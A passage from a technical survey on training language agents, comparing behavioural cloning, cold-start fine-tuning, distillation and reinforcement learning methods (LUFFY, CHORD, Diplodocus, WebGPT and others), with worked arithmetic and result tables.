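The expert succeeded 27.7% of the time. Plain distillation did not collapse here, although the learners were the same sizes as those Wang, Zhang and colleagues used and the expert came from the same model family. The collapse they saw may therefore depend on the training settings as much as on the method.

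Both studies conclude that the expert's scores become unreliable late in an attempt, because the expert assigns the learner's text lower and lower probabilities. That evidence is ambiguous, since a good expert should also assign a low probability to a bad move. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* found that a stronger model could often still finish the task from such states. Still, some selection seems sensible, and in *SAGE-OPD* (2026) the program chooses which turns to apply the expert's scores to and how much weight to give them.

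Gradually reducing the expert's share matters more than having an expert present. When Li, Zheng and colleagues kept that share fixed at a quarter, the 1.7-billion-parameter learner succeeded 16.1% of the time, no better than with plain distillation. With the share fixed at three-quarters, it succeeded 14.8% of the time. Its partial-credit score rose as its success rate fell, which suggests that it copied intermediate steps well but had too little practice at finishing tasks alone. The coding agents that took turns with an expert might therefore have done even better if the expert's share had fallen further, below 60%.

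## Copying first, reinforcement learning second

Fading out the expert during training is a gradual version of an older method, in which the learner finishes cloning before reinforcement learning begins. Language model developers call a short cloning stage like this a cold start. It gives reinforcement learning some successes to strengthen, but it can also teach habits that the reward does not remove.

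### Why the order helps

Group-based reinforcement learning needs at least one success in a group. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 8 attempts, a 1% success rate gives at least one success in about 8% of groups, and a 20% rate in about 83%. A group in which every attempt succeeds is no use either, so the share of useful groups is

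1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ.

| Success rate | At least one success in 8 | Useful groups | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | 8% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 34% | 24 |
| 20% | 83% | 83% | 10 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 100% | 57% | 14 |

A cold start that raises the success rate from 1% to 20% therefore cuts the attempts needed for each useful group by a factor of almost 11. At $7.50 an attempt, the price Erdil and colleagues expected for long tasks, the cost of a useful group falls from about $780 to $72. Further cloning that raises the success rate to 50% saves only two more attempts per useful group, so a cold start can be short. Larger groups are an alternative, but at a 1% success rate a group needs 178 attempts to have the same 83% chance of being useful.

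The table assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. An agent that always solves one task in five and never solves the others also averages 20%, but none of its groups is useful.

### Go, with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used both stages. A neural network first learned to predict people's moves from about 30 million positions in online games, and it got 57% of them right. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself, with winning as the only reward. The resulting network beat the cloned one in more than 80% of games. The finished program still used the cloned network to suggest moves for its look-ahead search. The cloned network worked better there, presumably because people choose a wider variety of promising moves. DeepMind used games played by the stronger network to train another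 network to judge who was winning.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and started from random play, given only the rules. On each move, a search guided by the network found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network learned to predict the search's choices, so it was still copying an expert, in this case its own search. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

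Go has two advantages that most language-agent tasks lack. First, one side wins every game, so even a beginner playing against a copy of itself wins half the time and always produces both wins and losses to learn from. An agent fixing a bug has no equally weak opponent to guarantee it some successes. Second, the rules of Go define which moves are legal, so the program can choose from a list, whereas most strings of text a language agent could write are not valid commands.

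### Minecraft from video

Minecraft shows how hard it can be to find a first success. A player acts 20 times a second with a mouse and keyboard, and a player already facing a tree needs 60 consecutive attack actions to collect one log. A policy that attacks with probability one half at each step would do this about once in a billion billion tries.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this problem by cloning play from online videos. They recorded contractors' keypresses and mouse movements during 1,962 hours of play, and trained a model on these recordings to infer the action between video frames. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the model is also given the later frames. It identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. They used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then cloned the play.

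The clone collected wood and sometimes built a crafting table, which players need for most later tools. It built 0.19 tables per hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. That rate is poor, but high enough for reinforcement learning to improve on. The agent learned to make stone tools through further cloning on smaller, more specific datasets, and then diamond tools through reinforcement learning. Diamond tools take a proficient person over 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

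A general clone was not always a good enough starting point for reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that an agent trained directly from one failed to learn even the steps towards a pickaxe. The researchers suspected a quirk of the game's recipe book, where a player who clicks an item and closes the inventory too soon can see the item appear without having made it.

### A browser and a word game

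The obstacle was different in *WebGPT*. Pretrained GPT-3 could already read and summarise, but it had not learned the commands for the text-based browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues therefore collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions. They did not expect cloning alone to take the model far beyond human performance, so they also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and trained a reward model on most of them.

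The reward model had two uses: training the clone further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from the original clone, and choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers written by the clone. People preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers to the clone's 58% of the time, and preferred the best-of-64 answers to the clone's 68% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are gains of 0.32 and 0.75 points, so selection helped more than twice as much. Combining the two methods brought no significant further benefit. However, selection requires 64 attempts for every question, whereas reinforcement learning needs no extra attempts once training is over.

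People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The cloned model could therefore already write better answers than it usually did, and the reward model helped by selecting them.

Cloning can also teach an agent to follow the rules. In the word game Adversarial Taboo, an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word without saying it by accident. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, were inspired by AlphaGo Zero, which was given the legal moves and learned without cloning. They needed cloning because the open models of the time did not reliably follow the rules. They had GPT-4 play both sides and cloned only the winner's moves. The models then played against copies of themselves and learned from both wins and losses. Over three rounds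 of this training, their scores on separate reasoning tests kept improving.

### From 42 demonstrations to 87%

In the household game ALFWorld, reinforcement learning can add a lot to cloning from a small set of demonstrations. In *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025) first trained GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, to copy seven demonstrations of each of six kinds of task. The agent then played ten rounds of 400 games and trained on its successes. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this form of reinforcement learning amounts to cloning the agent's own successful games.

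Successful games can still contain bad actions, such as trying to pick up a pencil that isn't there. The game displays "Nothing happens" after these actions, so Kruengkrai and Yoshino gave them zero weight in the loss but kept them in the history. They also made new training examples by inserting actions from failed games into successful games with the same goal.

| Training, each row adding to the last | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
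|---|---|---|
| Cloning 42 demonstrations | 48% | 35% |
| Training on its own successes | 76% | 68% |
| Zero weight for failed actions | 82% | 76% |
| Examples made from failed games | 87% | 78% |

Cloning took about five minutes on one graphics processor, and the ten rounds of play took about two hours. The agent improved even on tasks where the clone had done poorly. When it had to find and place two objects in familiar rooms, its success rate rose from 12% after cloning to 43% after training on its own successes, and to 70% with both additions.

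### Whether the first stage is needed

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) cites three conflicting positions on cloning before reinforcement learning. In its R1 report, DeepSeek treats a cold start, an initial stage of cloning, as necessary. In its Llama 4 report, Meta warns that too much cloning may constrain reinforcement learning. Another paper finds that reinforcement learning does better without any cloning first.

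DeepSeek's own results support a more limited conclusion. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 was first trained to clone thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It scored 59.0% after this cold start and 74.0% after reinforcement learning, still below R1-Zero. A second round of cloning and more reinforcement learning raised its score to 79.8%.

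The cold start therefore made the model easier to use, without clearly making it better at mathematics. The comparison is not exact, because R1's reinforcement learning also rewarded it for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its accuracy. R1-Zero could be trained without cloning partly because it already solved some problems, and because mathematics answers need no special commands. At a 15.6% success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one success if all problems were equally hard.

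Results for agents conflict more sharply. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search an encyclopaedia, record facts in a fixed format and answer questions. For the cold start, the researchers used 600 of the model's own attempts, keeping only those with a correct answer and valid commands. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

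| Start | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| No cloning | 34.9% | 51.2% |
| Cold start | 32.3% | 49.5% |

The cold start did not raise the final score, but it made training more stable. Without it, the model sometimes collapsed during reinforcement learning and wrote garbled commands that the program could not run. This never happened after a cold start. The demonstrations contained no expert play, so the study provides little evidence on whether a stronger model's demonstrations would have raised the final score.

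In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a tool-using agent failed to learn through reinforcement learning without cloning first. The agent had to finish tasks with tools that had limited permissions, such as one that can only read a calendar, and avoid more powerful ones it didn't need. The limited tools returned an error on the first call and worked on the second, so the agent also had to learn to retry. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model started reinforcement learning directly, its reward soon fell to near zero and stayed there. When the model first cloned 1,994 trajectories from a much larger Qwen model, it then learned steadily with reinforcement learning and came close to the maximum reward.

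Yang and colleagues suggest that the model without cloning could not reliably write valid tool calls or keep up a coherent interaction. The reward may also have contributed. Before small adjustments, it was 1 for success with limited tools, −1 for using a powerful tool too soon, and 0.1 for most other failures. An agent that rarely succeeded could therefore raise its score from −1 to about 0.1 by doing nothing. In that case, the cold start helped by making success common enough that attempting the task could score as well as doing nothing.

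The search agent started out answering more than a third of the questions, so it had plenty of successes to learn from, while the tool-using agent apparently had few. Wang and colleagues' study of scouts found a similar contrast between the frozen lake and Sudoku when using reinforcement learning alone.

### What a good clone leaves to learn

When a cloned model is already strong, reinforcement learning may have little left to improve except speed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients. The agent asks about symptoms or test results, then chooses an action, such as whether to renew a prescription. Its score is the value of that action minus 0.03 for each question. The model first learned to copy 800 demonstrations, generated by rules that followed either the optimal strategy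 or a checklist.

| Training | All cases | High-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Cloning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

Cloning made the agent more careful with high-risk patients but also led it to ask healthy patients unnecessary questions. Reinforcement learning raised the average score by cutting questions, but some of those questions mattered for high-risk patients, and the score on high-risk cases fell. A developer looking only at the average would have missed this drop. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk and the researchers trained each version once.

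In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk cases from the demonstrations for a diagnosis task. The clone did well on average, scoring 0.337, but scored −0.285 on high-risk cases. Even so, at least one of its 12 attempts was near-optimal for every high-risk patient in the test. Reinforcement learning with an extra reward for informative questions raised the high-risk score to 0.092. The agent avoided some of its worst decisions but did not learn the right procedure, and the share of high-risk patients with at least one near-optimal attempt fell from 100% to 14%.

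When the researchers removed all high-risk demonstrations, the clone never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no examples of that choice to reward. The results come from single training runs with 14 high-risk test cases, but they suggest that adding the missing demonstrations is safer than relying on reward to teach the behaviour, even when the clone sometimes gets it right.

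### How too much cloning can hurt

Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, and long cloning can make them too similar. Suppose that at one point in a task the expert searches the code 90% of the time and reads the documentation 10% of the time, and that in this project only the documentation leads to a fix. A clone with the same probabilities reads the documentation at least once in 57% of groups of 8 attempts. If further cloning makes it search the code 99% of the time, the share falls to 8%. A test of the clone's most probable action would not detect this change, because that action is still to search the code.

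A clone's score can therefore be a poor predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning. Suppose one clone always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half of the time. The first scores higher, 60% against 50%, but reinforcement learning cannot improve it because the rewards within each group are identical. For the second, 99% of groups of 8 are useful because they contain both successes and failures.

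Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics to test how well the score after cloning predicts the score after reinforcement learning. In one set of runs with Llama 3, the first score explained only 43% of the variation in the second. They found that the main causes of this weak relationship were repetition and the choice of examples.

Repeating the same demonstrations helped at first. In most of the experiments, two passes over half of the examples worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. But with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the score after cloning kept rising for up to four passes, while the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. In another comparison, eight passes of cloning used four times as much computing as two and produced a better clone, but a visibly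 worse final model. With Qwen3, cloning substantially raised the initial score, but the score after reinforcement learning fell as cloning continued.

Short examples had a similar effect. Models that cloned only the shortest solutions improved quickly, probably because these solutions were close to what the models already wrote. But they ended up well behind models that had cloned a random selection. Developers often choose data by the score straight after cloning, which favours such examples. In some companies, separate teams handle cloning and reinforcement learning, so the cloning team can meet its target and still pass on a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

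These experiments used single answers to mathematics problems, so the best number of passes may differ for agents. Agents should still face the same underlying problem, since groups of identical attempts are useless in any task.

### When to switch

The most direct test is to let the clone attempt the training tasks several times and count the useful groups. A common measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If pᵢ is the success rate on task i, then

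pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

Pass@k with a large k shows how many tasks offer anything to learn from. Kang and colleagues found that it predicted the final result much better than the ordinary score did. The loss on held-out demonstrations was another good predictor, because it rises when a model becomes too confident. In the documentation example, it would rise from 0.33 to 0.47. This loss doesn't measure what happens in the learner's own states, but it can show that cloning has gone on too long.

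A developer can save several versions of the clone during training and compare their scores and held-out losses. Kang and colleagues recommend discarding any version that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another. A short trial of reinforcement learning is a less reliable way to choose, because the version that improves fastest at first may not finish best.

The held-out demonstrations should come from the same source as the training data. In the Minecraft study, loss on the contractors' games began to rise after 7 passes over the online videos, but loss on held-out videos kept falling, and the clone's play did not get noticeably worse. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently or that their recordings may have looked different.

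Murphy and Saenz use two tests before starting reinforcement learning. One measures how much there is to gain, as the difference between the value of the best possible strategy and that of the best single action taken without asking questions. The difference was 0.161 in their diagnosis task but only 0.075 in a task about drug doses. In the drug-dose task, an extra reward for informative questions brought the number of questions close to the ideal but did not raise the overall score. Nobody can calculate the best strategy for a codebase, so a developer would have to use the expert's success rate as a rough substitute.

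In the other test, the agent attempts each case 12 times, and the test checks whether at least one attempt is nearly as good as the best strategy. If none is, the agent needs more demonstrations. But an agent that succeeds 5% of the time fails all 12 attempts more than half of the time. With 95% confidence, 12 failures rule out only success rates above about 22%, while 64 failures rule out rates above about 5%.

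Passing both tests does not guarantee a good result. The diagnosis task passed them before any cloning, but reinforcement learning on the final score alone reduced the average number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8, although the best strategy uses nearly 4. Developers should also run the tests separately for each important kind of task. The clone trained on too few high-risk patients found a near-optimal course of action in 93% of all cases, which hid its poor typical performance on those patients, who mattered most.

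The switch can also be automatic. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that clones when the model's success rate is below a set threshold and uses reinforcement learning when it is above. With groups of 8, a threshold between 5% and 20% makes sense, because the share of useful groups rises from a third to more than four-fifths over that range.

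## Using expert data and reward in the same training stage

A developer can keep using expert data during reinforcement learning instead of finishing cloning first. The expert data gives the learner something to learn from when all its own attempts fail. However, the learner may keep imitating the expert after imitation stops helping, or lose habits of its own that worked.

### One formula for the methods

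Li, Qiang and colleagues, whose May 2026 study tried DAgger on coding agents, also put the main training methods into one formula. Each update looks for the policy π that maximises

E[w(s, a) · log π(a | s)] − λ · Ω(π).

E is the average over the states s and actions a in the training data. The weight w(s, a) sets how strongly the update raises the probability of a in s, and a negative weight lowers that probability. Ω is an optional penalty, such as the KL divergence from a reference policy, and λ is its strength. The update treats the states, actions and weights as fixed and changes only the policy.

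| Method | Who reaches the states | Who supplies the actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Expert | Expert | 1 |
| DAgger | Expert and learner | Expert | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner | Advantage |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner | Expert's log-probability minus the learner's |

The formula shows which parts of the methods a developer can combine, though it doesn't make them equivalent. For example, they can weight expert actions by their advantages, or have the learner act from states that the expert reached.

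### A penalty for leaving the cloned policy

One way to combine them is to keep the cloned policy, π_c, as the reference in the penalty. For a single decision with reward r(a), the learner then maximises

Σ π(a) · r(a) − b · KL(π‖π_c),

where b sets the price of moving away from the clone. WebGPT's reinforcement learning used a penalty of this kind, and Jiang and colleagues write the objective of most post-training in this form.

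The best policy has a simple formula. Define

π*(a) = π_c(a) · exp(r(a)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = b · log[π*(a)/π_c(a)] + b · log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

b · log Z − b · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each probability under the cloned policy by exp(reward/b) and rescales the results to sum to one.

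Each extra point of reward multiplies an action's odds by e^(1/b). If the clone takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, the second action's share rises to 0.1e / (0.9 + 0.1e), or 23%, at b = 1. At b = 0.25, it rises to 0.1e⁴ / (0.9 + 0.1e⁴), or 86%.

In a predictable environment, the same arithmetic applies to whole attempts. A clone that solves a task 10% of the time would solve it 86% of the time at b = 0.25. As b approaches zero, the failures disappear, but the penalty preserves the relative frequencies of the clone's different ways of succeeding if the reward is the same for all of them.

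The penalty also preserves the clone's gaps, because an action to which the clone gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. An action with a probability of one in a million reaches even odds only if b falls to about 0.07, and a value that low does little to protect the rest of the clone's behaviour.

A developer can also protect some behaviours more than others. Sorokin and colleagues, whose tiny agents learned English only from demonstrations, keep a frozen copy of the cloned policy as a reference for language. During reinforcement learning, they still use expert responses to train the wording that accompanies the agent's actions, while the agent also learns from its rewards.

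### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

The penalty can matter even when reward is plentiful, because in some games an agent does better if it fits in with the other players. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres and reveal their moves at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so a player who never cooperates will rarely do well. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

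Self-play, which trains an agent against copies of itself, can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average against anyone in a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. This guarantee does not hold when the game involves cooperation, because a group can cooperate by many different conventions and people use only a few of them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example: agents that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

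An earlier agent, DORA, had this problem. It learned without human games and became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it played well only with copies of itself. Starting self-play from a policy cloned from human games helped, but the agent still drifted from human play as training continued.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a penalty for leaving the cloned human policy. On each turn, their agent, Diplodocus, considers up to 30 likely moves for every player and simulates repeated rounds of play to estimate the value Q(a) of each move. It gives move a a probability proportional to

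exp[(Q(a) + b · log π_c(a)) / (κ + b)].

The temperature κ shrinks over the rounds. When it reaches zero, the expression becomes π_c(a) · exp(Q(a)/b), which is the optimum derived above with Q in place of the reward.

The penalty mainly serves to predict the other players' moves. Diplodocus models these players with values of b from 0.0001 to 0.1, then chooses its own moves with b = 0.0001. At b = 0.1, an extra percentage point of the final score multiplies a move's odds by only 1.1, so how people usually play matters more than the move's value. At b = 0.0001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, and the agent almost always takes the move with the highest estimated value. On the first turn it uses b = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

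Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The table also gives scores from games among AI agents. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each.

| Agent | Use of human games | Score among agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty in training | 28% | 27% |
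| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty in training | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Training against six clones | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Clone as starting point only | 15% | Did not play |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength. With 50 games per agent, standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the lead over DORA is convincing but the lead over BRBot and the best people is not. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest. They also chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

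BRBot's result shows why it is not enough to clone human players and then train an agent to exploit the clones. Clones blunder more often than the people they copy, so the agent learns to rely on blunders. Diplodocus's simulated opponents play like people but avoid the worst moves.

In November 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which plays the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation through written messages. Its planner used the same kind of penalty to predict people's moves and choose its own. A language model trained on messages from human games then wrote messages to fit the plan, so Cicero did not have to learn English by trying to win. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

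### A cloning term in the loss

A penalty toward a clone can't teach anything the clone doesn't do. Adding the cloning loss itself can, because the demonstrations stay in the training data:

L = (1 − μ) · L_RL + μ · L_clone.

Suppose the expert in the two-action example takes the unrewarded action 90% of the time. The best policy then takes the rewarded action 32% of the time at μ = 0.5 and 90% of the time at μ = 0.1. The cloning term measures divergence in the opposite order from the penalty, so at any fixed μ the learner has to keep some probability on every action the expert takes, including its mistakes.

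Adding a cloning term with a constant weight to reinforcement learning gives poor results. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 45.5 across six benchmarks and cloning alone averaged 44.1, but reinforcement learning with an added cloning term averaged 40.1. The combination also took more computing time than most of the alternatives, because the model imitated the expert's very long answers, which slowed every practice attempt.

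Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, using constant weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. The larger weights reduced performance, and the smallest did not significantly improve on reinforcement learning alone. They attribute this to the learner having to accommodate two ways of reasoning throughout training. The expert's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, while the learner's averaged 659 before training.

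### Expert attempts among the learner's own

Yan and colleagues' own method, LUFFY, adds one expert solution to each group of seven attempts by the learner. The advantage of each of the eight is its reward minus the group's mean reward. If all seven of the learner's attempts fail, the expert solution has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has −1/8, so the learner can still learn from the group. If six of the seven succeed, the expert solution's advantage falls to 1/8. Imitation therefore has less influence on each problem as the learner gets better at it, without a preset schedule.

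The update is designed for tokens the learner wrote, so the expert's tokens need a correction. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by the learner's probability for it divided by the expert's. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1, which lets them use existing solutions from any model. The factor is then p, the learner's probability for the token.

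Expert tokens that the learner would hardly ever write now have almost no effect, even though they may be the ones that contain the new skill. In the experiments, the learner reinforced expert tokens that it already favoured, its attempts soon became too similar, and an early lead over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared. LUFFY therefore replaces p with p/(p + 0.1), which gives rare tokens more influence. The table shows how strongly one expert token changes the learner's score for that token, before multiplying by the advantage. The last column is for a method called CHORD.

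| Learner's probability for the token | Cloning | Origin correction | LUFFY | CHORD with token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

LUFFY averaged 50.1 on the six benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for cloning followed by reinforcement learning. It also improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hard problems where reinforcement learning alone failed. The method still depends on a good estimate of how much to trust each expert token. Its shaping function is a practical fix, and Yan and colleagues chose the function's constant by experiment.

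### Weights that change during training

Zhang, Xie and colleagues' CHORD method lowers the weight of the cloning term, μ, during training. In their experiments, μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. Cloning followed by reinforcement learning is the extreme case, in which μ drops abruptly from 1 to 0.

The gradual version scored 60.8 on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 58.4 for the best two-stage training and 52.1 for reinforcement learning alone. But performance still fell at first, as the expert's style replaced the learner's, and the final model's answers were nearly as long as the expert's. The schedule also needs tuning. A version that set μ from the current average reward worked only after a lot of adjustment.

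A second version of CHORD keeps μ constant and multiplies each expert token's loss by p(1 − p), so tokens that the learner finds very likely or very unlikely have little influence. It should therefore be slow to teach a command that the learner almost never writes, whereas LUFFY's shaping is meant to help the learner pick up such unlikely tokens. This version of CHORD scored 62.5 on AMC with answers less than half as long.

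On single-turn tool use, the differences were much smaller. The version with token weights scored 78.5, reinforcement learning alone scored 77.1, and two-stage training scored 77.2 after light cloning and 76.1 after more cloning. The learner could already find successes on these tasks, so the expert data helped less.

Other methods set the balance between expert data and reward automatically. Jiang and colleagues describe AMFT, which learns this balance during training, and SRFT, which combines the imitation and reinforcement learning losses in one stage.

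### Starting partway along an expert trajectory

Reinforcement learning can also start near the end of an expert trajectory, as in one version of the distillation method TCOD. A learner that gets each turn right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would complete 0.5% of 50-turn tasks alone, but 35% if the expert had already played the first 40 turns.

The starting point can then move back to an earlier turn. If practice raises the learner's reliability to 99% on each of the last ten turns, it succeeds 32% of the time from turn 31, even though turns 31 to 40 are new to it. If practice at every stage brings the same improvement, the learner succeeds 23% of the time when it first plays the whole task. At each stage, most groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures.

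Versions of this idea use the expert's part differently. Prefix sampling, which Jiang and colleagues describe, clones the expert's opening and applies reinforcement learning to the learner's continuation. BREAD branches several attempts from points along the expert's solution. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) trains on hard problems using openings written by other policies.

For a mathematics problem, the expert's opening steps are only text. An agent also needs the environment to be in the state those steps produced, so the program has to restore a saved copy or repeat the expert's commands and get the same results. This is easy in a sandboxed codebase but often impossible on a live website. Because the learner starts from the expert's states, it also gets no practice at recovering from its own early mistakes until the starting point moves back to the beginning of the task.

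### Corrected comparisons with two-stage training

Many of these methods were reported to score higher than cloning followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that software bugs had weakened the cloned models in those comparisons. To save memory, training programs process a batch in several parts and add up the gradients. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed on only the first part's gradient when the optimiser ran on the CPU. A smaller bug weighted examples wrongly. Fixing both raised one cloned model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0.

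The table compares the scores of corrected two-stage training with those that the mixed methods' developers reported. All the methods used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same 46,000 problems with solutions. The last column covers science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
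| Cloning alone | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Prefix sampling | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

In mathematics, corrected cloning alone beat LUFFY and prefix sampling. The gap was much wider with Llama, which had seen little mathematics in pretraining. Two-stage training averaged 43.7, and the best mixed method averaged 21.5. After cloning, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the possible reward, whereas the mixed methods began near zero and improved slowly. LUFFY's training reward hardly rose in this comparison, although Yan and colleagues had reported steady progress on their own set of hard problems.

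These results remove most of the evidence that mixing is better when expert solutions are plentiful. They are weaker evidence about scarce demonstrations, because every training problem had a demonstration. Limozin and colleagues also did not test tool use or CHORD, whose mathematics experiments used only 5,000 demonstrations.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared ways of mixing expert data with reinforcement learning on multi-turn tool-use tasks in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. Under reinforcement learning alone, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's performance suddenly fell to nearly zero. Its replies had shrunk to a marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by one that ends the turn. The model could still use tools when the format changed, so it had not lost the skill. Cloning tool-use examples before reinforcement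 learning kept this model stable. A 1.7-billion-parameter model still sometimes collapsed after cloning, but it reached a much higher score first.

Methods that used expert guidance and reward in the same update often had a mismatch between the two kinds of data. One inserted correct trajectories into the learner's group, as LUFFY does, but omitted LUFFY's correction for their origin. Another gave the learner a written hint while it acted and removed the hint for the update. Alternating between cloning and reinforcement learning was more stable. After a round of reinforcement learning, the learner cloned correct solutions to the tasks it had failed every time, and the share of reinforcement learning grew during training. But this method performed worse when the format or content of the tasks changed.

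### Learning from outcomes without rewards

All the methods so far need a reward, and many real environments don't provide one. A website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in every field correctly. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the environment's replies instead. At each state in the expert's demonstrations, the learner proposes several alternative actions, and the program carries them out and records what happens next. These records become training data in two ways.

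- **Implicit world modelling** trains the learner to predict the environment's reply to each action, including the expert's. For example, it learns which error message follows an invalid date. It then clones the demonstrations as usual.
- **Self-reflection** gives the learner the outcomes of the expert's action and of an alternative, and has it write an explanation of why the expert's action was better. The learner then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action, with the original demonstrations mixed in.

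Under the single formula, self-reflection is still cloning, with expert states, expert actions and a weight of 1, but with better reasoning added. World modelling doesn't fit the formula because it trains the model to predict observations rather than actions. It is similar to leaving the environment's tokens unmasked during training, except that the environment's replies also follow actions the expert didn't take.

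Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested both methods with three models on eight benchmarks, using the same number of training steps as plain cloning. Both methods beat cloning in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Results are success rates, except for the search questions, which are scored by overlap with the right answer.

| Benchmark | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
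|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

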